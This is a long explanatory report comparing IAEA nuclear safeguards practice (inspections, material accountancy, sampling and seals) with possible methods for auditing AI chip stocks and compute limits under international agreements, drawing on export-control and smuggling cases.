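# Can nuclear safeguards methods and inspectors be used to audit AI computing?

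## What nuclear inspectors do and what auditing AI compute would mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It opened in 1957 and has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states, according to *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026). It also checks states' civilian nuclear material through safeguards, which *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026) describes as technical measures for verifying that material in peaceful activities does not end up in nuclear weapons. Agreements between the IAEA and each state give inspectors their right of entry. Most of these agreements follow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

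Auditing AI compute, the processing capacity used to build and run AI systems, would be a related job, with chips in place of nuclear material. The largest systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, housed in big buildings with large power supplies. People who want international limits on AI think inspectors could count those chips, much as IAEA inspectors count nuclear fuel.

No treaty today gives the IAEA or any other body the task of auditing AI computing. Inspectors may enter a reactor hall because the state has signed an agreement about nuclear material, but they have no corresponding right to enter a data centre and count its processors. States would first have to agree on a rule for AI computing, and the usefulness of nuclear methods would depend a good deal on what that rule limits.

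### An ordinary inspection

Nuclear inspections start with the accounts that plant operators keep of their nuclear material. Operators report to a national authority, which passes the figures to the IAEA. In Japan, 2,177 holders of controlled material sent 4,958 accounting reports to the regulator in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). The regulator forwarded the required reports through the foreign ministry. It also spent 144 person-days on its own inspections at 127 facilities and other sites, partly by accompanying IAEA inspectors. IAEA inspectors in Japan therefore check accounts that the regulator has already reviewed. An AI inspectorate would need similar national authorities to do this work, or would have to do it itself.

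How often inspectors visit depends on the country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. Staff assigned to a state work out the routes by which it could obtain weapons material and estimate whether each would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. Routes that are short or involve sensitive material, such as highly enriched uranium, get more frequent and more intensive checks. The staff then choose which measures to use and how often, and try to serve several purposes with one visit.

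*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) gives a timetable for a visit to an average nuclear power plant. The inspector flies in the evening before, leaves the hotel at six in the morning, drives for three hours and waits at the plant for an escort. The inspector then meets the operator and a representative of the national authority for fifteen minutes to agree on a plan of activities. Checking the accounts takes another half-hour to an hour. The inspector checks that the fuel the plant has bought, stored and used is consistent with the level at which the reactor has been running. A plant that reported a full year at high power and hardly any spent fuel would have to explain the discrepancy. Getting a whole-body radiation scan, a dosimeter and protective clothing takes another hour before anyone enters the reactor hall.

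The inspector has two to four hours inside, and usually goes from the seals on the reactor to the fresh fuel store, the spent fuel pond and the IAEA's own cameras. A seal is a uniquely identifiable fastening that nobody should be able to open and reclose without leaving a trace. The inspector checks that it is intact and is the one the IAEA attached. If so, the IAEA can keep relying on its earlier count of the fuel behind it.

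Inspectors have to measure what is in the spent fuel pond, which may hold thousands of assemblies, the bundles of rods that have come out of the reactor, under as much as 16 metres of water. An inspector leans out over the pond, wearing a harness at some plants, and uses a viewer that detects Cerenkov light, the blue glow around strongly radioactive fuel in water. If the last verified count was 1,200 assemblies, and the operator has since reported moving 60 from the reactor to the pond and shipping none away, the inspector should find 1,260 assemblies with the glow of irradiated fuel. If a steel dummy had replaced a missing assembly, the count would still be correct, but the dummy would not produce the glow.

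After lunch the inspector works for two to four more hours in the hall, elsewhere in the plant or on the accounts, then holds a closing meeting with the operator and the national authority about anything that needs following up. The inspector leaves at about four, having walked and climbed about five kilometres. Other visits are much bigger. A fuel fabrication plant may take a week, and checking the full inventory of a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. Inspectors also compare the building with the design information the state submitted, to confirm that the operator has not altered or misused the plant.

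Some of this work happens without an inspector present. ČEZ's *International Inspectors Check Spent Nuclear Fuel Relocation at Temelín* describes a Czech power plant where spent fuel stays in a pool beside the reactor for about ten years. An IAEA camera monitors the pool throughout that time and sends its images directly to Vienna.

### From the visit to the annual conclusion

The agency then compares what its inspectors saw with the state's declarations and with other information it holds. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes this step as verifying both correctness, meaning that the declared items are as declared, and completeness, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Visits to declared plants cannot establish completeness on their own. The IAEA publishes its conclusions each year in the Safeguards Statement.

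In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 such activities, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the same year the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

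The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026) summarises the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025, which again covers 190 states. North Korea is not included because the IAEA did no verification there. The IAEA's conclusions about a state depend on the kind of agreement it has. A comprehensive agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material. Many states have also added an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

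| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities; evaluation of possible undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
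| Comprehensive only (Iran) | 1 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities at facilities that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect; no conclusion for material at some of the others |
| Comprehensive, with an outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Voluntary (the five nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 treaty) | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
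| Limited to particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's strongest conclusion, which it drew for 75 states, rests on finding no sign that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activity. After nearly seventy years, the agency can draw that conclusion for fewer than half of the states it covers. Promises of stronger conclusions from an AI inspectorate in its first decade would therefore warrant some skepticism.

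Iran's row is there because inspectors lacked access. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Iran has kept inspectors from verifying anything in the field except the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material that includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency knows how to measure enriched uranium but could not get to this material.

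The row for the nuclear-weapon states matters for AI because it includes the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI chips. The IAEA learned to track everything a state declares by working in countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States and China, its inspectors work only at facilities selected from those the government has offered. The countries an AI agreement would most need to cover therefore have the least experience of being inspected under full safeguards.

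### What an AI auditor would find on site

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time, and this arithmetic is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. It can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity.

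A data centre is the building that houses the chips. Technicians mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, stack the servers in racks and connect them with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and a good deal more for the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. Companies are building these sites without planning for inspection. The alternative, which the nuclear industry calls safeguards by design, is to plan for verification from the first drawings. Madden points out that this reduces the risk of expensive refitting later.

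A training run is the process that produces a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During the run the chips work through a body of text or other data piece by piece and adjust the parameters a little each time, so that the model's predictions improve. For the common kind of language model, engineers estimate the total computation by a simple rule:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of data

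Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion pieces of text thus takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the design uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text, only those count. Chips seldom reach their top speed. At 40 per cent of it, 20,000 H100s would need about 87 days for this run, and 60,000 would need about 29.

The same chips can also run a finished model for its users (inference), and most large operators do both. A visitor cannot tell by looking at a chip afterwards which of the two it was used for. A reactor, by contrast, changes the composition of nuclear fuel and makes it intensely radioactive for years. Much of an inspector's work at a spent fuel pond depends on these changes.

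### Three rules an auditor might have to check

The simplest rule would cap the number of chips that a state or company may hold. Checking it would be much like the work at the pond. The auditor takes the last verified number, adds declared arrivals, subtracts declared departures, and visits the site to check the result. The agreement would have to set the cap. For nuclear material, the IAEA's yardstick is the significant quantity, roughly the amount that might be enough for one explosive device. The main practical difference is that a chip is small enough to carry out in a bag, while a fuel assembly for a common type of reactor is about four metres long, weighs several hundred kilograms and is dangerous to approach after use.

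Under a cap on the computation used in any one training run, a chip count is still useful, but only as an upper bound on what a site could have done. An H100 running at full speed for a year does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a site working alone would need roughly 3,200 of them to reach it within the year. It would need only about 1,600 if the operator used lower-precision arithmetic that runs about twice as fast on the same chip. For smaller sites, a reliable count is enough to show that they could not have reached the limit that year. A site with 20,000 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed could pass the limit in under five months, or it could spend those months answering users' questions. The chip count would be the same either way, so the auditor would have to establish what the chips ran and for how long. Defining a single run is also difficult, because an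 operator can stop training, save the model and resume next month, or at another site, under a different name.

A ban on a kind of training, such as training a model to break into computer systems or design pathogens, would be even harder to audit. Measuring the amount of computation would help little, because adapting an existing model can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to make it. The auditor would need to know what data the training used and what behaviour it rewarded, and companies guard both as trade secrets. The closest safeguards method is checking a plant against its declared design. A nuclear inspector can do this by following the pipes, but software has no physical layout to trace, and an operator can replace it in the time an inspector takes to enter the site.

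The nuclear comparison is therefore weaker for rules about how people use chips than for rules about what chips they own. People who think first of a cap on chips are more likely to find the IAEA a good model than people who think first of forbidden training. This difference may explain a fair amount of the disagreement over nuclear precedents for AI.

### What "transfer" means

Transfer means using something developed for safeguards to audit AI. It has four parts, which need to be judged separately because one can carry over without the others.

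Only some of the inspectors' equipment would be useful in a data centre. A seal that shows whether someone has opened a reactor can do the same for a server cabinet, but the Cerenkov viewer would have no use there.

Procedure here means the order and method of the work. Nuclear inspectors hold an opening meeting, agree on a plan, audit the accounts and make a physical check. The same sequence would also work for AI chips, with a register of chips replacing the fuel ledger, even if the inspectors needed entirely new instruments.

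An experienced inspector notices when a plant's figures do not fit the way it has been running. This habit is useful anywhere, but it depends on knowing what normal operation looks like. Henriques reports that the IAEA has recruited mostly physicists, chemists and engineers. Someone with that background may be very good at questioning an operator's account of a reactor but unable to tell whether an AI training log is plausible.

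Organisational practice covers how the inspectorate runs itself. At the IAEA, for instance, a staff group drafts the inspection approach for a state, several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review the draft, and the deputy director general for safeguards approves it. This means no single official decides how closely to inspect a country. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same arrangement, since it does not depend on nuclear equipment.

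## Counting the stock: nuclear material and AI chips

An inspectorate enforcing a cap on AI chips needs a count it can defend if an operator disputes it. For nuclear material, the count comes from material accountancy, which means keeping and checking a ledger of how much each facility holds, receives and ships. Most of this method would also work for chips, which are easier to account for in one respect. Deciding how many missing chips would matter is harder.

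### The nuclear ledger

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how nuclear sites are divided into material balance areas for accounting. The operator can determine everything that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, everything inside it. A state may ask for a special area around a production step that involves commercial secrets. It can also group many small holders of nuclear material into one catch-all area.

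The operator of an area records every receipt, shipment and other change, and so always has a running total, the book inventory. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, listing every item or batch actually present. The state sends this list to the IAEA, and inspectors compare it with the ledger and with the material itself. The closing stock then becomes the opening stock of the next period. The difference between the books and the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for:

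material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Receipts" here means all increases, and "shipments" means all decreases. For example, plutonium that forms in a reactor counts as a receipt, and measured waste counts as a shipment.

The IAEA also compares ledgers with each other, a process it calls transit matching. It pairs each reported shipment with a reported receipt, domestic or foreign, and tells states the results twice a year. An operator who wants to hide a container by reporting it as shipped therefore needs someone else to report receiving it.

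A register of chips could copy all of this bookkeeping with few changes. A data hall could be a balance area, and a hall with secret equipment could be a special one. Universities with a few servers each could share a catch-all area.

### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its checks around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

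| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either one as a pure compound, such as an oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

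The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. The IAEA uses such estimates to work out a detection time, which is the time available to notice a step such as a diversion before the state completes its route to a weapon. The detection time determines how often inspectors need to check. For example, they need to visit stored plutonium oxide more often than the same plutonium inside spent fuel.

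These figures date from 1977, when an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical values for significant quantities, detection times and detection probabilities, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. They later went into the *Safeguards Glossary*. An AI agreement could also start from a provisional figure, but it could not leave that figure unchanged for nearly fifty years, for reasons given below.

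### Why a plutonium plant's books never quite balance

Much nuclear material is a powder or a liquid. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, and the operator has to estimate the amount from volumes, weights and samples. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent in such a plant's plutonium balance. It expects 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 25 per cent for a separate waste store.

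A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would therefore have a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Suppose the inspectors raise an alarm when the books show a loss of more than two standard errors, or 160 kg. The alarm would go off about 2.3 per cent of the time if nothing had been stolen, and about 2.9 per cent of the time if someone had stolen 8 kg. A thief would have to take about 290 kg for the chance of an alarm to reach 95 per cent.

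Closing the books more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect. If the operator closed them every month, each balance would cover about 670 kg and have a standard error of nearly 7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out a little. A thief who took a few hundred grams at a time would still be hard to catch by accountancy alone, and inspectors at these plants also rely on seals and cameras.

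### Chips come in whole numbers

A chip is a separate item with a serial number. The IAEA already treats areas that hold only separate items, such as intact fuel assemblies, differently from areas that process powders and liquids. Where there are only separate items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 3,000 and counts 108,984 at the end, then 100,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 − 108,984 = 16 chips are unaccounted for. The operator cannot blame measurement error, and because the ledger lists serial numbers, the auditor knows which chips to ask about. Chip auditors would mostly not need the measurement statistics that take up a large part of nuclear accountancy, or the scales and radiation detectors. An IAEA inspector's experience in reconciling shipping papers with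 stock lists would still be useful.

Broken chips complicate the count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would discard about 450 a year. An operator who wanted 16 chips for another purpose could report them as broken. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating shipments and discards. To counter this, the agency keeps nuclear material under safeguards until it has determined that the material is used up, too diluted to be useful or practically impossible to recover. A chip register could likewise keep each chip on the books until an auditor has seen it destroyed or its maker has confirmed getting it back.

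Another concealment method on the IAEA's list is to borrow material from a second facility while inspectors are at the first. To counter this, the agency sometimes inspects both at once or arrives at random on short notice. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines random visits with "mailbox" declarations, in which the operator files production data in near real time, before knowing whether inspectors will come to check them. Data centres already keep electronic inventories, so they could probably adopt this cheaply. Serial numbers also make borrowing harder, because a borrowed chip's number won't match the inventory unless someone changes the label.

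### How many chips to check

Checking all 100,000 chips by hand would take too long, so inspectors would draw a random sample. Let N be the number of chips on the books, n the number the inspectors check and d the number that are missing or fake. Any particular missing chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectorate will accept a chance β of missing the diversion, it sets that expression equal to β and solves for n:

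n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a stock of 100,000 chips (N) and a 5 per cent chance of missing a diversion (β), inspectors need about 300 checks to detect the diversion of 1,000 chips and about 17,100 to detect the diversion of 16. The IAEA usually plans for detection probabilities lower than 95 per cent, using 20, 50 or 90 per cent depending on how important the material is.

| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Checks for 20% detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
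|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 220 | 690 | 2,280 | 2,950 |
| 16 | 1,390 | 4,240 | 13,400 | 17,100 |

Repeated inspections can compensate for a low chance of detection on each visit. If each visit uses a fresh random sample and has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a shortage, four visits have about a 94 per cent chance of catching one that lasts through all of them.

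The formula assumes that a check always exposes a fake. If checks miss half of the fakes, the inspectors need twice as many checks. The formula also leaves out the layout of the building. With eight chips to a server, inspectors checking 17,100 randomly chosen chips would have to visit about 9,700 of the site's 12,500 servers. At five minutes a chip, this would take ten people about 18 working days, somewhat longer than a team of the same size needs for the full inventory of a large nuclear facility. One person could check the 300-chip sample in about three days.

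The work also grows with the stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If all of them were recorded, inspectors would need about 60,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 1,000 were missing from anywhere in the stock. To detect that 16 were missing, they would need about 3.4 million. No inspectorate is going to do that many by hand, so it would need either a higher threshold or a way to check chips automatically.

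### Is the chip real, and is it here?

Reading a serial number is quick, but it only shows that a label is in the right place. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men connected with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

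Nuclear inspectors look for the Cerenkov glow to tell real fuel assemblies from dummies. Attestation is a rough counterpart for advanced AI chips. Each chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica would fail this check even if it had the right sticker. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity through attestation while they are powered on. They also advise inspectors to test that equipment works, check labels for tampering, and compare the credentials of the people they meet with names the company submitted beforehand.

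Software could, in principle, test every chip at a site in one pass, so inspectors would not need to sample for authenticity. The test would not show where the chips are, because an operator could forward the random number to a genuine chip in another country and send back its response. Inspectors would therefore still want a physical sample. They could choose a server, have someone disconnect it, and confirm that its chips stop responding. Timing signals, a form of remote monitoring, can also help locate a chip between visits.

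Attestation has a further weakness for an international agreement because it depends on the manufacturer's records. Nvidia is an American company, and Chinese inspectors might reasonably ask how they could be sure that nobody had made a second chip with the same key. Checking spent fuel by its Cerenkov light avoids this problem because the fuel's own radiation produces the light, so inspectors don't have to rely on a manufacturer.

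### What would be a significant quantity of compute?

Everything in the sampling table depends on d, the number of missing chips that would matter. The IAEA can start from the physics of a bomb when it sets the equivalent amount for plutonium, but people who draft AI agreements have no comparable starting point, and their figures differ widely.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. The lowest is in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would set it at 10^27. Most of the four also include a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins. The last column below shows how many H100s would reach each limit in a year at 40 per cent of top speed.

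| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring from | H100s to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or the speed of 100 H100s | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or the speed of 1,000 H100s | 80,000 |

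The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the inspectorates needed to enforce them would differ too. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 800 chips are missing from a site of 100,000, inspectors would need to check about 370 chips, or about 3,700 if only 80 were missing. Under a ban at 10^27 operations, a loss of either size would hardly matter by itself.

The figure of 16 H100s makes some sense within its own draft, though it looks extreme next to the others. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, an amount they could reach in about six months. They would pass the monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

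Time enters differently than it does for plutonium. Eight kilograms is enough for a device whether the state waits a week or a decade, while a small number of chips can make up for its size by running longer. An AI inspectorate could still calculate something like a detection time:

time available = compute threshold ÷ (missing chips × speed of each)

Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 1,000 missing H100s would take 29 days to reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, about 290 days to reach 10^25, and 79 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors would have to come every few weeks if the threshold were 10^24. At 10^27, an annual count would be more than enough for a loss of that size, but not for a loss of 100,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in nine or ten months.

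### A threshold that will not stay put

The amount of computation needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better training methods, whereas nobody expects the amount of plutonium in a bomb to halve in the next few years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to cover dangerous abilities has to come down over time. Faster chips also make auditing harder because the same computation fits into a smaller building, and so do methods for training across distant machines with slow connections.

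Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for some dangerous ability every year, and that a ban at 10^25 FLOP covers it today. In three years, the threshold would have to drop to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same ability. Reaching that in a year would take 100 H100s, compared with 800 for the original threshold. Inspectors at a 100,000-chip site would then have to sample about 2,950 chips instead of about 370. The halving rate is only illustrative, but at any steady rate of improvement the inspectors' work grows even if the number of chips stays the same.

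Existing law faces the opposite pressure, to raise its threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this number is fixed, while the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. More and more models therefore cross the threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. A regulator who wants to single out the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as the industry grows, whereas one who wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to lower it. An agreement would be hard to update if it did not state which of these aims it served.

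It would also need someone to check the figures, as inspectors check a nuclear operator's accounts. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on companies' own reports of the computation they used, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

### Starting the ledger at the factory

A register is most reliable if it covers chips from the moment they are made. Chip production is so concentrated that inspectors at a handful of plants could see nearly every new AI chip in the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

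Full nuclear safeguards procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover uranium in a mine. For chips, the natural equivalent might be packaging, when a processor and its memory become one working product. Before that, a factory has wafers that each hold many unfinished chips. Some are defective, and manufacturers treat the share that works as a trade secret. Auditors would also need to check this earlier stage to some extent, since a plant could otherwise report good chips as scrap.

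Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip in the ledger from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. Transfers to anyone outside the agreement would be presumed forbidden, and a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They think this would be enough with today's industry, because advanced chip factories are too large and complex to build in secret. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is a large omission for a treaty between the two.

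They also expect the industry to remain concentrated in the coming years. Ansari is less confident and thinks the opportunity is narrowing. Ansari is mainly concerned about new security features inside the chips, which could take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. A register of serial numbers is less likely to come too late, because it needs no new hardware and could begin with the chips now leaving the factories.

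A factory ledger also has to record the buyer. In November 2026, the American government reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). An accurate count of the chips leaving a plant is of little use if the customer's name is false.

### Export audits as a rehearsal

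The nearest thing to chip inspection today is the enforcement of American export controls by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the export licences and filings the bureau holds show how many chips went to a customer over time (the receipts in the accountancy equation), but not how many the customer has now (the closing stock). One exception is a programme for approved foreign data centres, which have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

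A paper audit would trace a random sample of chips through contracts, customs documents, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. Documents are easy to forge, and the trail can pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and then one of many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits to data centres as highly effective but expensive, and propose that accredited private auditors do some of them, under a system that does not exist yet. The IAEA does not delegate its conclusions to private firms, although it relies on national authorities and their accounts.

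They also give a high rating to a method that has no nuclear equivalent, because spent fuel assemblies could not be sent away for checking in this way. The bureau would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that was secretly in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. Staff would check each chip they received for signs of a swapped label and then return it. Data centres already replace failed chips, so removing a few more each year would be a small burden, and inspectors would not have to travel. However, the deadline only tests whether a chip is in the right country, and gives little evidence of which building it was in. An international inspectorate would also need its own collection points, since few governments would send chips to a rival's embassy.

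Congress may soon make some checks on exported AI chips compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require the chips to have a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The options include facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. The act may be included in the annual defence bill.

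Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the inspection option in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which describes it as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or else operators can move things before the auditors arrive. IAEA practice partly supports this. The agency schedules many of its visits, but it adds random and short-notice ones where borrowing and substitution are a concern. The case for surprise inspections is stronger for chips because racks of servers are much easier to move than spent fuel.

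### Chips that are already off the books

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

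The hearings did not establish how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considers the most important open question. McGuire says Huang gave evasive answers about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre.

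A register with transit matching would have answered much of that question routinely. Each resale would have needed an entry from the seller and another from the buyer, so Megaspeed's total would have gone up whoever sold it the chips. An auditor could then have visited its data centres and compared the total with the chips in the racks. Nvidia's sales records could not provide this total because they covered only the first sale.

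A register that starts now would still have to account for the chips already in circulation, because the accountancy equation begins with the opening stock. If a state leaves 5,000 chips out of its first declaration and never mentions them again, every later balance will show no chips missing. The IAEA has the same problem with a country's initial report on its nuclear material, so it sends inspectors to verify that report before routine inspections begin.

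Production figures give a rough estimate of the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100 and one owner ran them all together at 40 per cent of top speed, they would reach the highest threshold among the proposed bans, 10^27 FLOP, in about a month. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, and many may be in ordinary use. An auditor could not tell from the ledger whether this was so, and would have to look for the buildings that house them.

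## Keeping the count valid between visits: seals, cameras and remote monitoring

Inspectors can vouch for a count of fuel or chips only on the day they make it. If nobody watches the stock afterwards, they have to count it all again at the next visit. The IAEA therefore uses containment and surveillance, meaning seals, cameras and similar devices that show whether anyone opened or moved something between inspections. According to ESARDA (2021), a European association of safeguards specialists, these devices keep earlier measurements valid and so reduce the need to repeat them. Inspectors call the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

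### Seals

A sealing system has three parts, according to the IAEA's equipment manual, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011): the container, the wire or cable that closes it, and the seal. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container but does not stop them from doing so. Inspectors have to check all three parts, because a thief might cut through the back of a box and leave the seal intact. A laser scanner can map the dents and pits in the container's surface, and comparing that map with an earlier one would show whether someone had cut the metal and welded it up again.

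The traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Its inner surface has random scratches and smears of solder. An inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where technicians compare these marks with earlier images. The scratches are much harder to forge than a serial number. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* reports that the IAEA verified over 17,000 passive seals, which contain no electronics, in 2021. According to the IAEA, it verified about 27,900 seals of all types that year.

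With the metal cap, inspectors learn the result only after the seal has reached Vienna. The agency is gradually replacing it with a passive seal that they can verify on the spot. Some older designs already allow this. One uses a bundle of plastic fibres whose ends form a random pattern inside the seal. The inspector shines a light through the fibres and compares the pattern with a reference picture. For underwater containers, the IAEA has bolts containing randomly arranged metal discs, which an ultrasonic reader can recognise. A pin in the bolt breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt.

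The standard electronic seal also records the time and length of every opening, which it detects by sending a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. According to the manual, there is no known way to splice the fibre between two pulses. The housing is lined with a foil of fine wires that detects drilling. If someone breaks in, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to prove its identity. An emergency battery with a life of about ten years ensures it has the power to do so. A newer electronic seal has begun to replace this model, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had installed it at eight facilities in four states.

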